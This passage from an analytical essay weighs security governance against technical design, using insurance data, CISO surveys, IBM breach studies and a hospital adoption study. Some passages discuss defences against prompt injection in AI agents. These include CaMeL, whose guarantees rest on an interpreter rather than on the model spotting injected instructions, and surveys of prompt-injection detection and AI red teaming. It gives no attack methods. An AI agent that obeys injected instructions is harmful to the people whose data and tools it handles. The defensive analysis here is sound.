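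This guarantee is much narrower than "123 secure libraries". It covers only what the test programs do with each library when they run in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Even then, a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer. The guarantee also assumes that a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor is accurate. Real deployments use x86 processors far more often, according to *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), which reports a proof about a complete x86 program.

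*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties someone has proved. A checker can confirm the proof, but people still have to decide whether the stated property is the right one and whether the model matches the real machine. For example, in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code of the messaging app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is under half a per cent of the proof's length, but it is still a lot to read, and a mistake in it could make the guarantee worthless.

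A proved property holds no matter who runs the software, provided that they run the proved version under the conditions the proof assumes. The organisation still has to ensure both. Where Claude had to patch a library first, a company with an older copy may still have the bug. Anthropic reported on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November 2026 it had told open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities found with its models, and knew of patches for 629. The share patched will presumably rise as projects respond, but each patch helps a company only once the company installs it.

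These proofs all concern ordinary software and don't show how a language model will behave. Designs like CaMeL make them relevant to AI agents because their security guarantees depend on an interpreter that someone could verify, rather than on the model.

### Insurance data on individual controls

If design matters most, controls that need little from staff should do well in data on real incidents. The best-known ranking of controls comes from general cybersecurity. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) gave multi-factor authentication (MFA) the low ranking mentioned in the first section. It compared customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. Computer Weekly reports that the customers were in the United States and Canada. During that period, 9.6% of them made a cyber claim or notified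 the insurer of a possible one.

For each question, Marsh McLennan divided the rate of such events among firms that answered "no" by the rate among firms that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means firms without the control had twice the rate.

| Control | Ratio | Firms with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces and restores standard settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% |
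| Advanced endpoint security (protection software on computers) | 2.23 | 82% |
| A monitoring centre with alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Internal phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The top result fits the case for design, since the software resets a changed setting without anyone having to notice the change. But only 4% of firms lacked this control. Marsh McLennan does not give the number of firms, but the published percentages imply that about 45% of those without the control had an event, compared with 8% of the rest. If the sample were 1,000 firms, the result would rest on 40 firms and about 18 events. A firm without this software in 2021 probably had other weaknesses too, which may account for some of those events.

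The control with the highest ratio also may not offer the largest remaining gain, because 96% of firms already have it. Even if the ratios were entirely causal, extending it to the other 4% would reduce the overall rate only from 9.6% to about 8.1%. If every firm patched high-severity flaws as quickly as those with the 7-day target, the rate would fall to about 5%. Automatic updates could achieve much of that reduction without requiring three quarters of firms to change their habits. The question was about a target, however, so some of the association may reflect the kind of firm that sets ambitious targets.

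The MFA results support the joint view instead. Firms that required MFA for remote logins had slightly fewer events than those that did not (a ratio of 1.25), but firms that required it for administrator accounts (0.85) or sensitive data (0.84) had slightly more. Firms that required it in all three places did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps only when a company deploys it broadly. A designer could answer that vendors should therefore sell products with MFA switched on for every account, which would leave customers less to get wrong.

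Organisational work has a larger role in newer data. A follow-up study summarised in Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025) reports that such planning ranked fourth, behind endpoint detection, monitoring and staff training. People have to attend the rehearsals and training, and usually have to act on the alerts from detection and monitoring. Rehearsing may stop an intrusion from growing into a claim, or well-run firms may simply be more likely to rehearse.

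The new ranking does not show that technical design has become less important. Insurers now require many of the basic controls, and a study can't measure the value of a control that every firm in it has. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that firms now differ mainly in how well they implement their controls. A design that protected every customer equally would not appear in such rankings, however many attacks it stopped.

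*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, whose authors both have ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, found that attack surface management (reducing what attackers can reach) and fast patching consistently ranked highest among interventions across studies. Suppliers can do part of both jobs by shipping products with remote access switched off and updates switched on, but they can't find a server that a customer has forgotten it owns.

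### Which tasks disappear and which move to the supplier

| Design | What the customer no longer does | What the supplier must do | What the customer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Find and switch off risky features | Choose safe settings | Refuse requests to loosen them |
| Phishing-resistant login | Rely on staff to spot fake login pages | Build the address check correctly | Replace lost keys without giving one to an impostor |
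| Automatic updates | Install each fix | Test fixes and protect the update system | Replace products that no longer get fixes |
| CaMeL | Rely on the model to spot injected instructions | Maintain the interpreter | Write policies and decide which tools to connect |
| Proved library | Search for the bugs that the proof rules out | Prove the right property again for each new version | Run the proved version |

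Some of these tasks disappear. With a passkey, nobody at the company or the supplier has to judge whether a login page looks genuine. Patching still has to be done, but the supplier now does it for everyone.

Moving a task from customers to their supplier can still be a large improvement. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 20% chance of installing a fix too late, which leaves 200 of them exposed on average. If the supplier installs the fixes itself and gets one in 100 wrong, the average falls to 10, but each mistake exposes all 1,000 customers at the same time. A study that compared those customers would find that their own governance hardly mattered for patching, but the supplier's governance would now matter to all of them.

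The customer can also still make exceptions, and secure designs create demand for them. If a strong model completes 13 fewer tasks in every 100 with CaMeL, employees will ask for another way to get those tasks done. A manager who lets them use an unprotected assistant for those tasks gives the attacker a way around CaMeL, even though the company has installed it correctly.

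## The case that AI governance measures record paperwork and confidence

A company that installs CaMeL and then lets staff use an unprotected assistant can truthfully tell a researcher that it has a secure design, an AI policy and a procedure for exceptions. Sceptics think much of the evidence on AI governance consists of answers like these. They accept that organisation could matter, but object that policies and maturity scores record what a company has written down and how confident its managers feel. Two companies with the same score may therefore have very different levels of protection.

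Perceived risk is how much danger a manager thinks the company is in, and measured harm is a count of incidents or losses. Researchers can collect perceived risk with a ten-minute questionnaire, but data on harm takes years to accumulate, and companies often keep it private.

### Policies without controls

In April and May 2026 the security advisory firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for their organisations' security. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) gives these results:

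| What the organisation has or does | Share |
|---|---|
| A stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| Alignment with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 61% |
| A formal register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Logging and monitoring of prompts | 31% |
| Periodic audits of its AI inventory | 23% |
| Prompt-injection detection and defences | 19% |
| AI-specific red teaming (staged attacks to find weaknesses) | 16% |
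| Output filtering | 15% |

Organisations can achieve the first three largely by writing documents. At least 47% of the sample, or seven in ten of those with a policy, have a policy but no prompt-injection detection, even if every organisation with detection also has a policy. About 71% had not run adversarial tests on their AI systems, so more than half of the organisations with a policy had never run such tests on the systems it covers. The other 29% presumably include some that ran a test once but do not count red teaming as a regular control. With 113 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to 9 points even in a random sample, but the gap between policies and controls is far larger.

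Some of these organisations may not need their own detection, because they only use a chatbot whose supplier screens the prompts. They are probably a minority, since IANS reports that 74% of AI environments draw data from outside sources, where an attacker can hide instructions.

The 19% may also overstate protection, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure coverage. The invented company's CISO could truthfully answer yes if the filter ran on only four of ten applications.

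### Why mature programmes report less risk

One result from the same survey seems to favour governance. CISOs with immature AI security programmes gave their organisation's present AI risk an average score of 7.8 out of 10, while those with mature programmes gave it only 3.7 (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*).

The trouble is that the same person supplied both the maturity and the risk rating. A confident CISO may give the programme a high mark and the risk a low one, whatever the facts are. Let M be an organisation's true maturity, R its true risk and c the CISO's confidence:

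reported maturity = M + c

reported risk = R − c

Suppose that M, R and c are unrelated and have the same variance across organisations, so maturity has no connection with risk. The two reports still have a correlation of −0.5, because c raises one and lowers the other. (Their covariance is −Var(c), and each has a variance of 2Var(c).) A researcher who saw only the reports would find a fairly strong association and might conclude that the programmes reduce risk.

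The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A team that tests its AI systems will find weaknesses, and its CISO may then rate the risk higher than a CISO whose team has never tested. Since most of the organisations had not tested, many of the ratings must be based on something other than test results.

The survey also asked CISOs how they expected to manage AI risk over the next 24 months. Lagonsin gives the differences between optimists and pessimists:

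| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| AI governance has a clearly defined owner | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

These are close to the organisational factors that matter under the joint view. Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, concludes that long-term confidence comes from informed leaders, clear accountability and a security team with enough capacity and budget. The causation may partly run the other way, since a confident CISO is probably more likely to describe the leadership as well informed.

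Mood is a less convincing explanation for the budget result. Whether a CISO controls a budget is a matter of fact, but the 31-point gap is almost the same as the 32-point gap for leaders' understanding of AI risk. If mood explained everything, the gap should be wider on questions of opinion. Budget control could still make a CISO optimistic without making the company safer, because people tend to trust plans they are in charge of. The table also can't show moderation, because it doesn't compare how well any control works in the two groups.

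### Governance and "readiness"

A larger survey has a similar problem with its outcomes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) announced the results of an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals, which the association carried out with Google Cloud in the summer of 2025. It compared organisations by the state of their AI governance policies:

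| | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adoption of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Have tried AI tools for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |

The second row covers security teams trying out AI as a tool, for example to detect intrusions, not testing AI systems for weaknesses. The association also reports that 65% of organisations with comprehensive policies already train staff on AI tools. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* adds that organisations with established governance were more confident about securing their AI systems.

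The survey results cover adoption, experimentation, training and confidence, but not the number of incidents. Adoption may even increase incidents, as it did for the well-governed firm in Choi's model, because each agent is another target for attackers. The results are therefore compatible with well-governed organisations having fewer incidents, more incidents or the same number. A comprehensive policy will often require training, so the association between them is partly a matter of definition.

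Google commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the association's analysts interpreted the results. Google sells AI services, so it benefits from the message that good governance lets customers adopt more of them. However, the respondents were not simply boasting, since 73% were neutral or lacked confidence when asked whether their organisation could carry out a security strategy for AI.

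### Complete inventories and shadow AI

The Purple Book Community's *State of AI Risk Management 2026 report* (2026) appears to offer direct evidence that confidence and reality differ. Of more than 650 senior security leaders, 86% said they had a complete inventory of their organisation's AI, but 59% reported shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Among those who said their inventory was complete, 57% also reported shadow AI.

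A company can have both a complete inventory and shadow AI, because its security team may list an unapproved chatbot that the sales department uses. But the community describes the shadow AI as "ungoverned", so even in that case the inventory has not brought the tools under control. For a company deciding where to install a filter, a list of applications is useful only if somebody can act on it.

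The answers about inventories do contain some information, because organisations that claimed a complete inventory admitted shadow AI somewhat less often than the rest, at 57% against roughly 70%. The second figure can be worked out from the published percentages. Overall, 59% of the sample admitted shadow AI, and 49% both admitted it and claimed a complete inventory (57% of 86%). The other 10 points must come from the 14% that claimed no complete inventory, which is roughly 70% of that group. The difference is small for a claim as strong as "complete", and rounding makes the 70% uncertain.

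The community's other main example is weaker. One of the report's headline findings is that 92% of leaders trust their tools to find vulnerabilities in AI-written code, although 70% have seen such vulnerabilities reach production. In the body of the report, 83% of leaders trust their tools, and the 92% applies only to organisations with confirmed vulnerabilities in production. The 70% includes suspected vulnerabilities. An organisation can confirm a vulnerability only after someone finds it, often with those tools, so it may have good reason to trust them to detect vulnerabilities. Detecting a flaw after release is different from preventing it. The security vendor ArmorCode, which hosts the report, has an interest in readers believing that their present tools fall short.

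### What IBM found at breached organisations

IBM's annual studies of data breaches look like better evidence because they start from real incidents. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have recently had a breach. IBM sponsors the research, then analyses and publishes the results.

IBM (2025) reported that 13% of 600 such organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of these lacked AI access controls. IBM (2026) reported AI breaches at more than 20% of 602 organisations, which were breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of those with AI breaches lacked proper access controls. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis of that year's study, explains that "proper" meant role-based access and multi-factor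 authentication on the models themselves. It puts the share with an AI-related breach at 21%, or about 126 organisations, of which about 116 lacked the controls and 10 had them.

IBM concluded in 2025 that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached", but its sample can't establish this because it included only organisations that had suffered a breach. A researcher would also need to know what share of organisations in general lack access controls to tell whether lacking them raises the risk.

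Imagine 1,000 organisations, of which 100 suffer an AI-related breach. As in IBM's study, 92 of those 100 lacked access controls and 8 had them. If 800 of the 1,000 lacked the controls, the risk was 92 in 800 (11.5%) without them and 8 in 200 (4%) with them. The risk ratio, which is the first risk divided by the second, is about 2.9. If 950 lacked the controls, the risk was 9.7% without them and 16% with them, so the organisations with controls did worse. In general, if q is the share of all organisations without the controls:

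risk ratio = (0.92 / q) ÷ (0.08 / (1 − q))

| Share of all organisations without the controls | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 92% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.6 |

The same 92% is therefore consistent with access controls preventing most AI breaches, having no effect or being associated with more breaches. The number of breaches doesn't affect the ratio, so studying more breached organisations would not show which is true.

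One possible value for q comes from IBM's whole 2026 sample, of which only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. That would make q 60% and the ratio 7.7. This is the most favourable reading of IBM's data, and it compares organisations whose AI was breached with organisations that had another kind of breach. But the two questions were worded differently. An organisation that had just lost data through its AI system might well decide that its access controls had not been "proper", while another with the same controls would report that it used them. If 40 of the 116 organisations had judged their controls this way, the ratio would fall to 1.

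The bias might also run in the other direction, because some organisations in the sample may have had no AI models to protect. They would count as lacking controls even though they had no AI to attack, so leaving them out would raise the ratio. Access controls plausibly reduce AI breaches, and IBM's figures mildly support this, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Even if the ratio of 7.7 were reliable, it would be weak evidence about governance. Role-based access and multi-factor authentication are technical controls, so a large ratio would show that those controls work, but not that they work better in well-governed organisations. Advocates of technical design could cite IBM's best-known AI figure at least as fairly as advocates of governance.

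### IBM's figures on governance itself

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), which quotes from IBM's 2026 report, says that 68% of the breached organisations lacked AI governance, up from 63% a year earlier. ComplexDiscovery breaks this down:

| AI governance policy | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 35% |
| In development | 22% | 33% |
| In place | 37% | 32% |

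The share of organisations with no policy at all fell, and the headline figure rose because more were still drafting one. IBM studies different organisations each year, so these shifts don't show that any organisation changed. Both columns cover only breached organisations, so the 68% has the same weakness as the 92%. Nobody can tell whether a policy helps without knowing how many organisations that weren't breached also lack a finished one.

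Security Management also quotes IBM's finding that only 19% of organisations coordinated their governance and security teams. IBM reasonably warned that the lack of collaboration "could lead to blind spots", but did not measure whether it did. As ComplexDiscovery points out, respondents could choose several practices from a list, so those who didn't choose this one may still have coordinated their teams. It is also unclear which organisations the 19% covers. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), only organisations with a policy in place answered the equivalent question. If IBM did the same in 2026, the 19% would amount to about 6% of the whole sample.

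IBM can compare breached organisations on what their breaches cost, since all of them had one. In the 2025 report, the formal signs of governance were among the factors with the smallest savings:

| Factor | Difference from the average breach cost |
|---|---|
| Security checks built into software development | −$227,000 |
| Encryption | −$208,000 |
| AI governance technology | −$192,000 |
| AI governance policies | −$147,000 |
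| A CISO in post | −$114,000 |
| Board-level oversight | −$111,000 |

This order, with boards and job titles at the bottom, is what a sceptic would expect, but it is weak support for the sceptic's case. The whole range in the table is less than 3% of the average breach cost of $4.44 million, and IBM analysed each factor without adjusting for the others. A company with an AI policy probably has encryption too, which may explain its saving.

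IBM acknowledges in its report that the sample was not random, so margins of error do not apply, and that respondents may not have answered accurately. It also believes that the sample favoured organisations with more mature security programmes. Few of these warnings appear in the press releases. IBM also sells products for the problems it describes. On the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the advice to control what AI agents can access links to IBM's HashiCorp Vault, and the advice on protecting data links to its Guardium software. These are reasons to be wary of the conclusions IBM draws from its percentages, though they do not make the percentages false.

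### Why policies and perceptions may still be informative

The gap between policies and controls in the IANS survey may be due to timing. IANS argues that companies deployed AI first, wrote the rules afterwards and are only now building the technical controls. A committee can write a policy in a month, while choosing, installing and tuning a detection tool might take a year. If so, many of the organisations with a policy but no detection are still working on their controls. The rise in unfinished policies in IBM's samples is consistent with this explanation.

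Symbolic adoption, for which researchers have found evidence in hospitals, would also produce a snapshot of many policies and few controls, so the sceptical explanation fits equally well. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by returning to the same organisations after a year or two, or more easily by asking when each one adopted its policy. If policies lead to controls, organisations with older policies should have more controls than organisations of similar size and industry with newer policies.

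Perceptions may also contain real information. A CISO sees failed audits, near misses and ignored warnings that no outsider can count, and a rating of 7.8 may be a fair summary of them. The IANS survey also provides some evidence that general mood doesn't explain all the answers. Kakolowski told Lagonsin that how organisations feel about AI risk today has "little bearing" on their confidence about managing it in future. If c were as large as in the equations above, confident CISOs should have rated today's risk low and tomorrow's prospects high, so the two answers would have been correlated. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* (2026) likewise reports that different factors influence the two answers. The correlation that confidence alone creates is therefore probably smaller than 0.5.

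Self-reports can also track harm when the questions are specific. In Marsh McLennan's insurance study, companies' own answers about matters such as administrator rights and patching deadlines were associated with large differences in claims. A question like "How mature is your programme?" leaves far more room for confidence to affect the answer. The maturity models that consultants use to score programmes also have measurement problems.

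The sceptics also rely on self-reports. Their main evidence, the 19% figure for prompt-injection detection, comes from the same CISOs as the maturity scores that the sceptics distrust. They can reasonably reply that an embarrassing answer deserves more trust than a flattering one, since few CISOs would deny having a control that they have. This supports the low figures for controls, but it doesn't show that organisations with policies are no safer than the rest, which none of these surveys tested.

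### Where the three views part

The views imply different results for the following experiment. Suppose 1,000 companies install the same prompt-injection filter, and a random half of them also get help with listing their AI applications, naming an owner for each filter and testing it every month. On the joint view, the filter should stop far more attacks in the companies that get help. People who put technical design first would expect a modest difference, and would rather spend the money on replacing the filter with something like CaMeL. Sceptics could accept either result, but they predict that if the help were only a policy template and a maturity assessment, the companies' scores would rise and their incidents would not fall.

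If a study found that governance scores made no difference to how well a control works, people who put design first would take it as evidence that the organisation hardly matters. Sceptics of governance measures would answer that the scores never measured the organisation. Supporters of the joint view might argue that the study was too small to detect an interaction, or that it recorded which companies owned the control but not where they ran it.

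Better measures of what companies do could settle part of this disagreement. Researchers could record the share of applications with a filter running, how long the security team takes to act on an alert, or how often someone has stopped a launch because a control was missing. If these records predicted how much harm a control prevents and maturity scores did not, the sceptics would be right that the scores are poor measures, and the joint view would still be right that organisation matters. If neither predicted it after accounting for the design each company used, the case for putting design first would be much stronger.

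## Does the way an organisation adopts security change what its controls achieve?

Researchers have studied this question mainly through breach records from hospitals, universities and companies. The evidence concerns general information security, such as firewalls, antivirus software and login systems, and applies to AI controls only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for how controls fail, since an unmaintained prompt filter can fail for the same reasons as an unmaintained firewall, but it is a poor guide to the size of any effect.

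### Symbolic and substantive adoption

Organisations sometimes adopt a security practice without building it into daily work. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) calls this symbolic adoption and illustrates it with a sticker advertising a burglar alarm, which can deter burglars even if the house has no alarm. The paper draws on institutional theory, a branch of sociology which holds that organisations often take up a practice because regulators, customers or peers expect it. Some go no further, because changing daily work to fit the practice is expensive and disruptive. A hospital with an outdated form of wireless encryption, or with a tool that its staff never learned to use, can truthfully report that it has the technology.

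Symbolic adoption may work for a time. Angst and colleagues expected attackers to recognise it eventually, so that breaches would rise at symbolic adopters and fall at substantive ones. They acknowledge that most organisations fall somewhere between the two. *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how company boards oversee cybersecurity, cites earlier research in which boards combined the two.

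The way researchers define symbolic adoption can prevent a study from testing whether how an organisation adopts a control changes its effect. Jang and Warkentin (2024), in *The Role of Blockchain Technology Adoption on Data Breaches*, call adoption symbolic when a firm gives the impression of using blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant record) without implementing it. They found that substantive adoption reduced breaches caused by insiders. Jang (2025), in *The impact of blockchain technology adoption on data breach incidents*, compared changes in breaches at firms that adopted blockchain with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. This is a sound way to study the technology, but a symbolic adopter in this sense doesn't have the technology. These studies therefore provide evidence on whether blockchain works, but not on whether it works better in some organisations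 than in others.

### How the hospital study sorted its hospitals

Angst and colleagues wanted to compare hospitals that all had security technology but used it differently. They followed about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a sample that grew from 3,998 to 5,882. Each year, they counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including antivirus software, firewalls, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners. They matched the hospitals to public records of data breaches and found 938.

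No database records whether a hospital adopts security symbolically. The researchers therefore used a growth mixture model, which looks for hidden groups with different histories:

1. The model assumes that every hospital belongs to one of two groups. Each group has its own breach probability in 2005 and its own trend afterwards, and the number of security tools can raise or lower both.
2. Software tries out a curve for each group. From a hospital's breach record, it calculates how probable it is that the hospital belongs to each one.
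3. It adjusts the curves, weighting each hospital by those probabilities, and repeats this until the curves fit the records as well as they can.
4. A separate calculation finds which characteristics of a hospital predict its group.

The model contains no information about how staff used the tools. Angst and colleagues named the groups by their characteristics instead. They had used institutional theory to predict that symbolic adopters would be older and smaller hospitals, in smaller hospital systems, run for profit, religious, engaged in teaching, and slow to take up new technology. They called one group symbolic because it matched all of these predictions except teaching; teaching hospitals tended to be in the other group. Profit status was by far the strongest predictor. A for-profit hospital's odds of being in the symbolic group were about 83 times those of a similar non-profit hospital.

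### More tools, more breaches

Across all hospitals, each additional security tool was associated with 41% higher odds of a breach in 2005. The association grew slightly over the following years, though that growth was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). Angst and colleagues had predicted that more tools would go with fewer breaches. They suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers, or that a hospital with many tools appears to have more worth stealing, but they tested neither explanation.

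They then let the association differ between the groups, which is a test of an interaction between security tools and the manner of adoption. The coefficients are on the log-odds scale, the natural logarithm of the odds of a breach:

| Association of one extra tool with breaches | Symbolic adopters | Substantive adopters |
|---|---|---|
| In 2005 | −0.12 (p = 0.52) | 0.38 (p < 0.01) |
| Change in each later year | 0.06 (p = 0.05) | 0.02 (p = 0.15) |

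Among symbolic adopters, the association between tools and breaches worsened significantly each year. Among substantive adopters it did not worsen, but the predicted fall in breaches did not appear either. Angst and colleagues conclude that substantive adoption prevents deterioration but does not bring improvement.

They also compared the groups' modelled breach probabilities for a hospital with an average number of tools. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points in 2005 to 37.8 by 2013. The abstract says that symbolic adoption "diminishes the effectiveness of IT security investments".

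### Do the tools work differently in the two groups?

The yearly figures of 0.06 and 0.02 don't differ significantly from each other, although only one is statistically significant at the usual threshold. The published standard errors imply that the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.034, if the two estimates are independent. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 23% of the time if the true figures were equal.

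In 2005, the association between tools and breaches differed significantly between the groups, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Extra tools went with more breaches only among substantive adopters. On the study's scale, the association stayed higher for substantive adopters in every year, because the yearly changes were too small to reverse the difference. The coefficients in the paper's appendix imply that by 2013 the association was 0.37 per tool for symbolic adopters and 0.54 for substantive ones.

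The same coefficients give these modelled breach probabilities for 2013:

| | One tool | Five tools | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic adopters | 20% | 53% | 33 points |
| Substantive adopters | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 points |

In percentage points, the extra tools went with a far larger increase among symbolic adopters. In odds, the increase was larger among substantive adopters, at almost ninefold compared with about fourfold for symbolic adopters. The choice of scale affects any claim of moderation, and here it determines which group had the larger increase. The 38-point gap between the groups does not resolve this, because it does not compare hospitals that have more tools with hospitals that have fewer. The gap is already 20 points among hospitals with one tool.

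### Are the groups really symbolic and substantive adopters?

The model sorted hospitals by their breach histories, so differences between the groups' histories are to be expected. Similarly, if 1,000 people each toss a coin nine times, a researcher can pick out those whose heads came mostly in the later tosses. This group will show a steep upward trend in heads that the others lack, even though all the coins are ordinary.

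Angst and colleagues guarded against this by checking whether two groups fit the data better than one. They did, by a modest margin (8,857.7 against 8,867.8 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better), and a model with three groups failed to produce a solution. The check supports the view that hospitals followed different paths, but it can't show that the manner of adoption caused the difference. That inference depends on the groups' characteristics, which have other possible explanations. Older hospitals, for instance, have more outdated computer systems, as the researchers point out, and those may be easier to break into however seriously the staff take security.

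The size of the groups is another reason for doubt. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013. If the average symbolic adopter had a 38% chance of a breach that year, there were at most about 320 of them, or 5% of hospitals, even if all 121 were symbolic adopters. The model would have to class at least 95% of American hospitals as substantive adopters. It seems more likely that the model picked out a small group of hospitals with breaches late in the period.

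Some of those hospitals may have shared a single incident. When a hospital system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted one for every hospital it owned, because more than 77% of hospitals used a patient index shared across their system and a breach could therefore affect all the members. Under this method, one incident at a chain of 100 hospitals counts as 100 breaches. An earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, which did not count this way, found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515. Their yearly totals also vary widely, from 9 in 2005 to 202, then 37, then 150.

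For-profit hospitals tend to belong to large chains (correlation 0.62), so one late incident at a for-profit chain could have produced much of the "symbolic" group. The published code also treats each hospital as an independent case. If many of the breaches were a single event, the standard errors are too small and the results are less certain than they appear.

Counting tools is a further weakness, because the measure gives a firewall the same weight as an iris scanner and the data do not show whether a tool protects the whole hospital or one department. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. If so, a count of tools leaves out the more important factor. The count is also an average over all nine years, so it includes tools that a hospital bought after a breach. However, Angst and colleagues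 report similar results from tests with earlier and later years.

The study provides weak evidence that symbolic adoption makes security technology less effective. It is still valuable because it covers thousands of organisations over nine years and examines whether they all benefit equally from that technology.

### Better detection can look like worse security

A breach enters the public record only if somebody discovers it and the organisation makes it known:

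recorded breaches = actual breaches × share discovered × share made public

Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. One of the ten technologies they count is intrusion detection, which is meant to discover attacks. A hospital that installs it may therefore record more breaches even if it has fewer.

This can reverse the apparent effect of good organisation. In the invented example below, a careless hospital and a well-run one buy the same detection tool, and each discloses every breach it discovers. The careless hospital ignores most alerts and still discovers 10% of its breaches. The well-run hospital acts on its alerts, which halves its breaches and raises the share it discovers from 10% to 30%.

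| | Actual breaches before and after | Recorded breaches before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Careless hospital | 10 → 9 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Well-run hospital | 10 → 5 | 1.0 → 1.5 |

The tool prevented five breaches at the well-run hospital and one at the careless hospital. Someone with only the public records would conclude that it helped the careless hospital and harmed the well-run one. The real data have a similar pattern in 2005, when extra tools were associated with more recorded breaches only among substantive adopters. Better detection could explain that, though breach records alone cannot establish whether it does. If it does, the groups may be correctly named, and the study would understate the benefit of substantive adoption.

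S&P Global, which scores companies on cybersecurity, found that those with higher scores were more likely to track and report incidents, while those that published no information about breaches tended to have the lowest scores. It cautions that regulation and industry customs may explain part of the pattern. A company's score may also rise because it discloses more. Even so, a researcher who assumes that companies are secure because they report no breaches will tend to favour those that know least about their own systems.

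Changes in the law and in record-keeping can also create trends. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that much of the academic work relies on breach notification laws, because without them there would be few public records to study. The main source for the hospital study began listing breaches in 2005, which probably explains why that year has only nine. Angst and colleagues infer that security technology takes at least a year to take effect, because breaches among substantive adopters rose from 2005 to 2006 and then levelled off. The same pattern would appear if the list had been incomplete in its first year. They found that leaving out 2005 made no meaningful difference to their results, but without that year there is no initial rise to suggest a delay.

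### Israeli firms and a government directive

A survey of Israeli companies allows a more direct comparison, because it measured the manner of adoption separately from incidents. In 2017 Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued more than 140 pages of security instructions. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed 993 firms that knew of the instructions, 384 of which claimed to have implemented them fully. The researchers doubt that these firms followed every page, and interpret the claim as a sign of vigilance.

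They also recorded whether each firm had six basic controls: strong passwords, timely updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. The table gives the share of firms that had to deal with a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

| | Without all six controls | With all six controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive not fully implemented | 41% | 65% | +24 points |
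| Directive fully implemented | 38% | 47% | +9 points |

Having all six controls went with more attacks whether or not a firm had implemented the directive, probably because attractive targets buy more security and because firms buy it after an attack. But the increase was 9 points among firms that had implemented the directive and 24 points among those that had not, an interaction of 9 − 24 = −15 points. The published shares imply a standard error of between 6 and 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

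Moderation would produce this pattern, but Gandal and colleagues offer another explanation. They think vigilant firms installed their controls before any attack, while many of the others did so afterwards. The survey did not collect installation dates, so we can't tell from the table whether the firms differed in what their controls achieved or in when they installed them.

The outcome is also ambiguous, because firms were asked about attacks they had to handle, including failed attempts, and a firm with good monitoring would handle more of these. If vigilant firms monitor more closely, they should have reported more attacks, but they reported fewer, so detection bias probably makes the interaction look smaller than it is. Despite its faults, this comparison supports the joint view better than the hospital study does.

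### Central decisions at universities

Organisations also differ in who chooses their computer systems, which at a university may be a central office or each department. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) studied 504 American institutions over four years and found fewer breaches where decisions were centralised. The association was stronger at universities with more varied systems, and strongest at public and research-intensive ones.

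*How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), from the researchers' own business school, Maryland Smith, gives their explanation. A single department can rarely afford a specialist in each of its systems, but a central office can hire specialists to serve the whole university. When one department discovers a weakness, the office can also warn the others and install a countermeasure everywhere.

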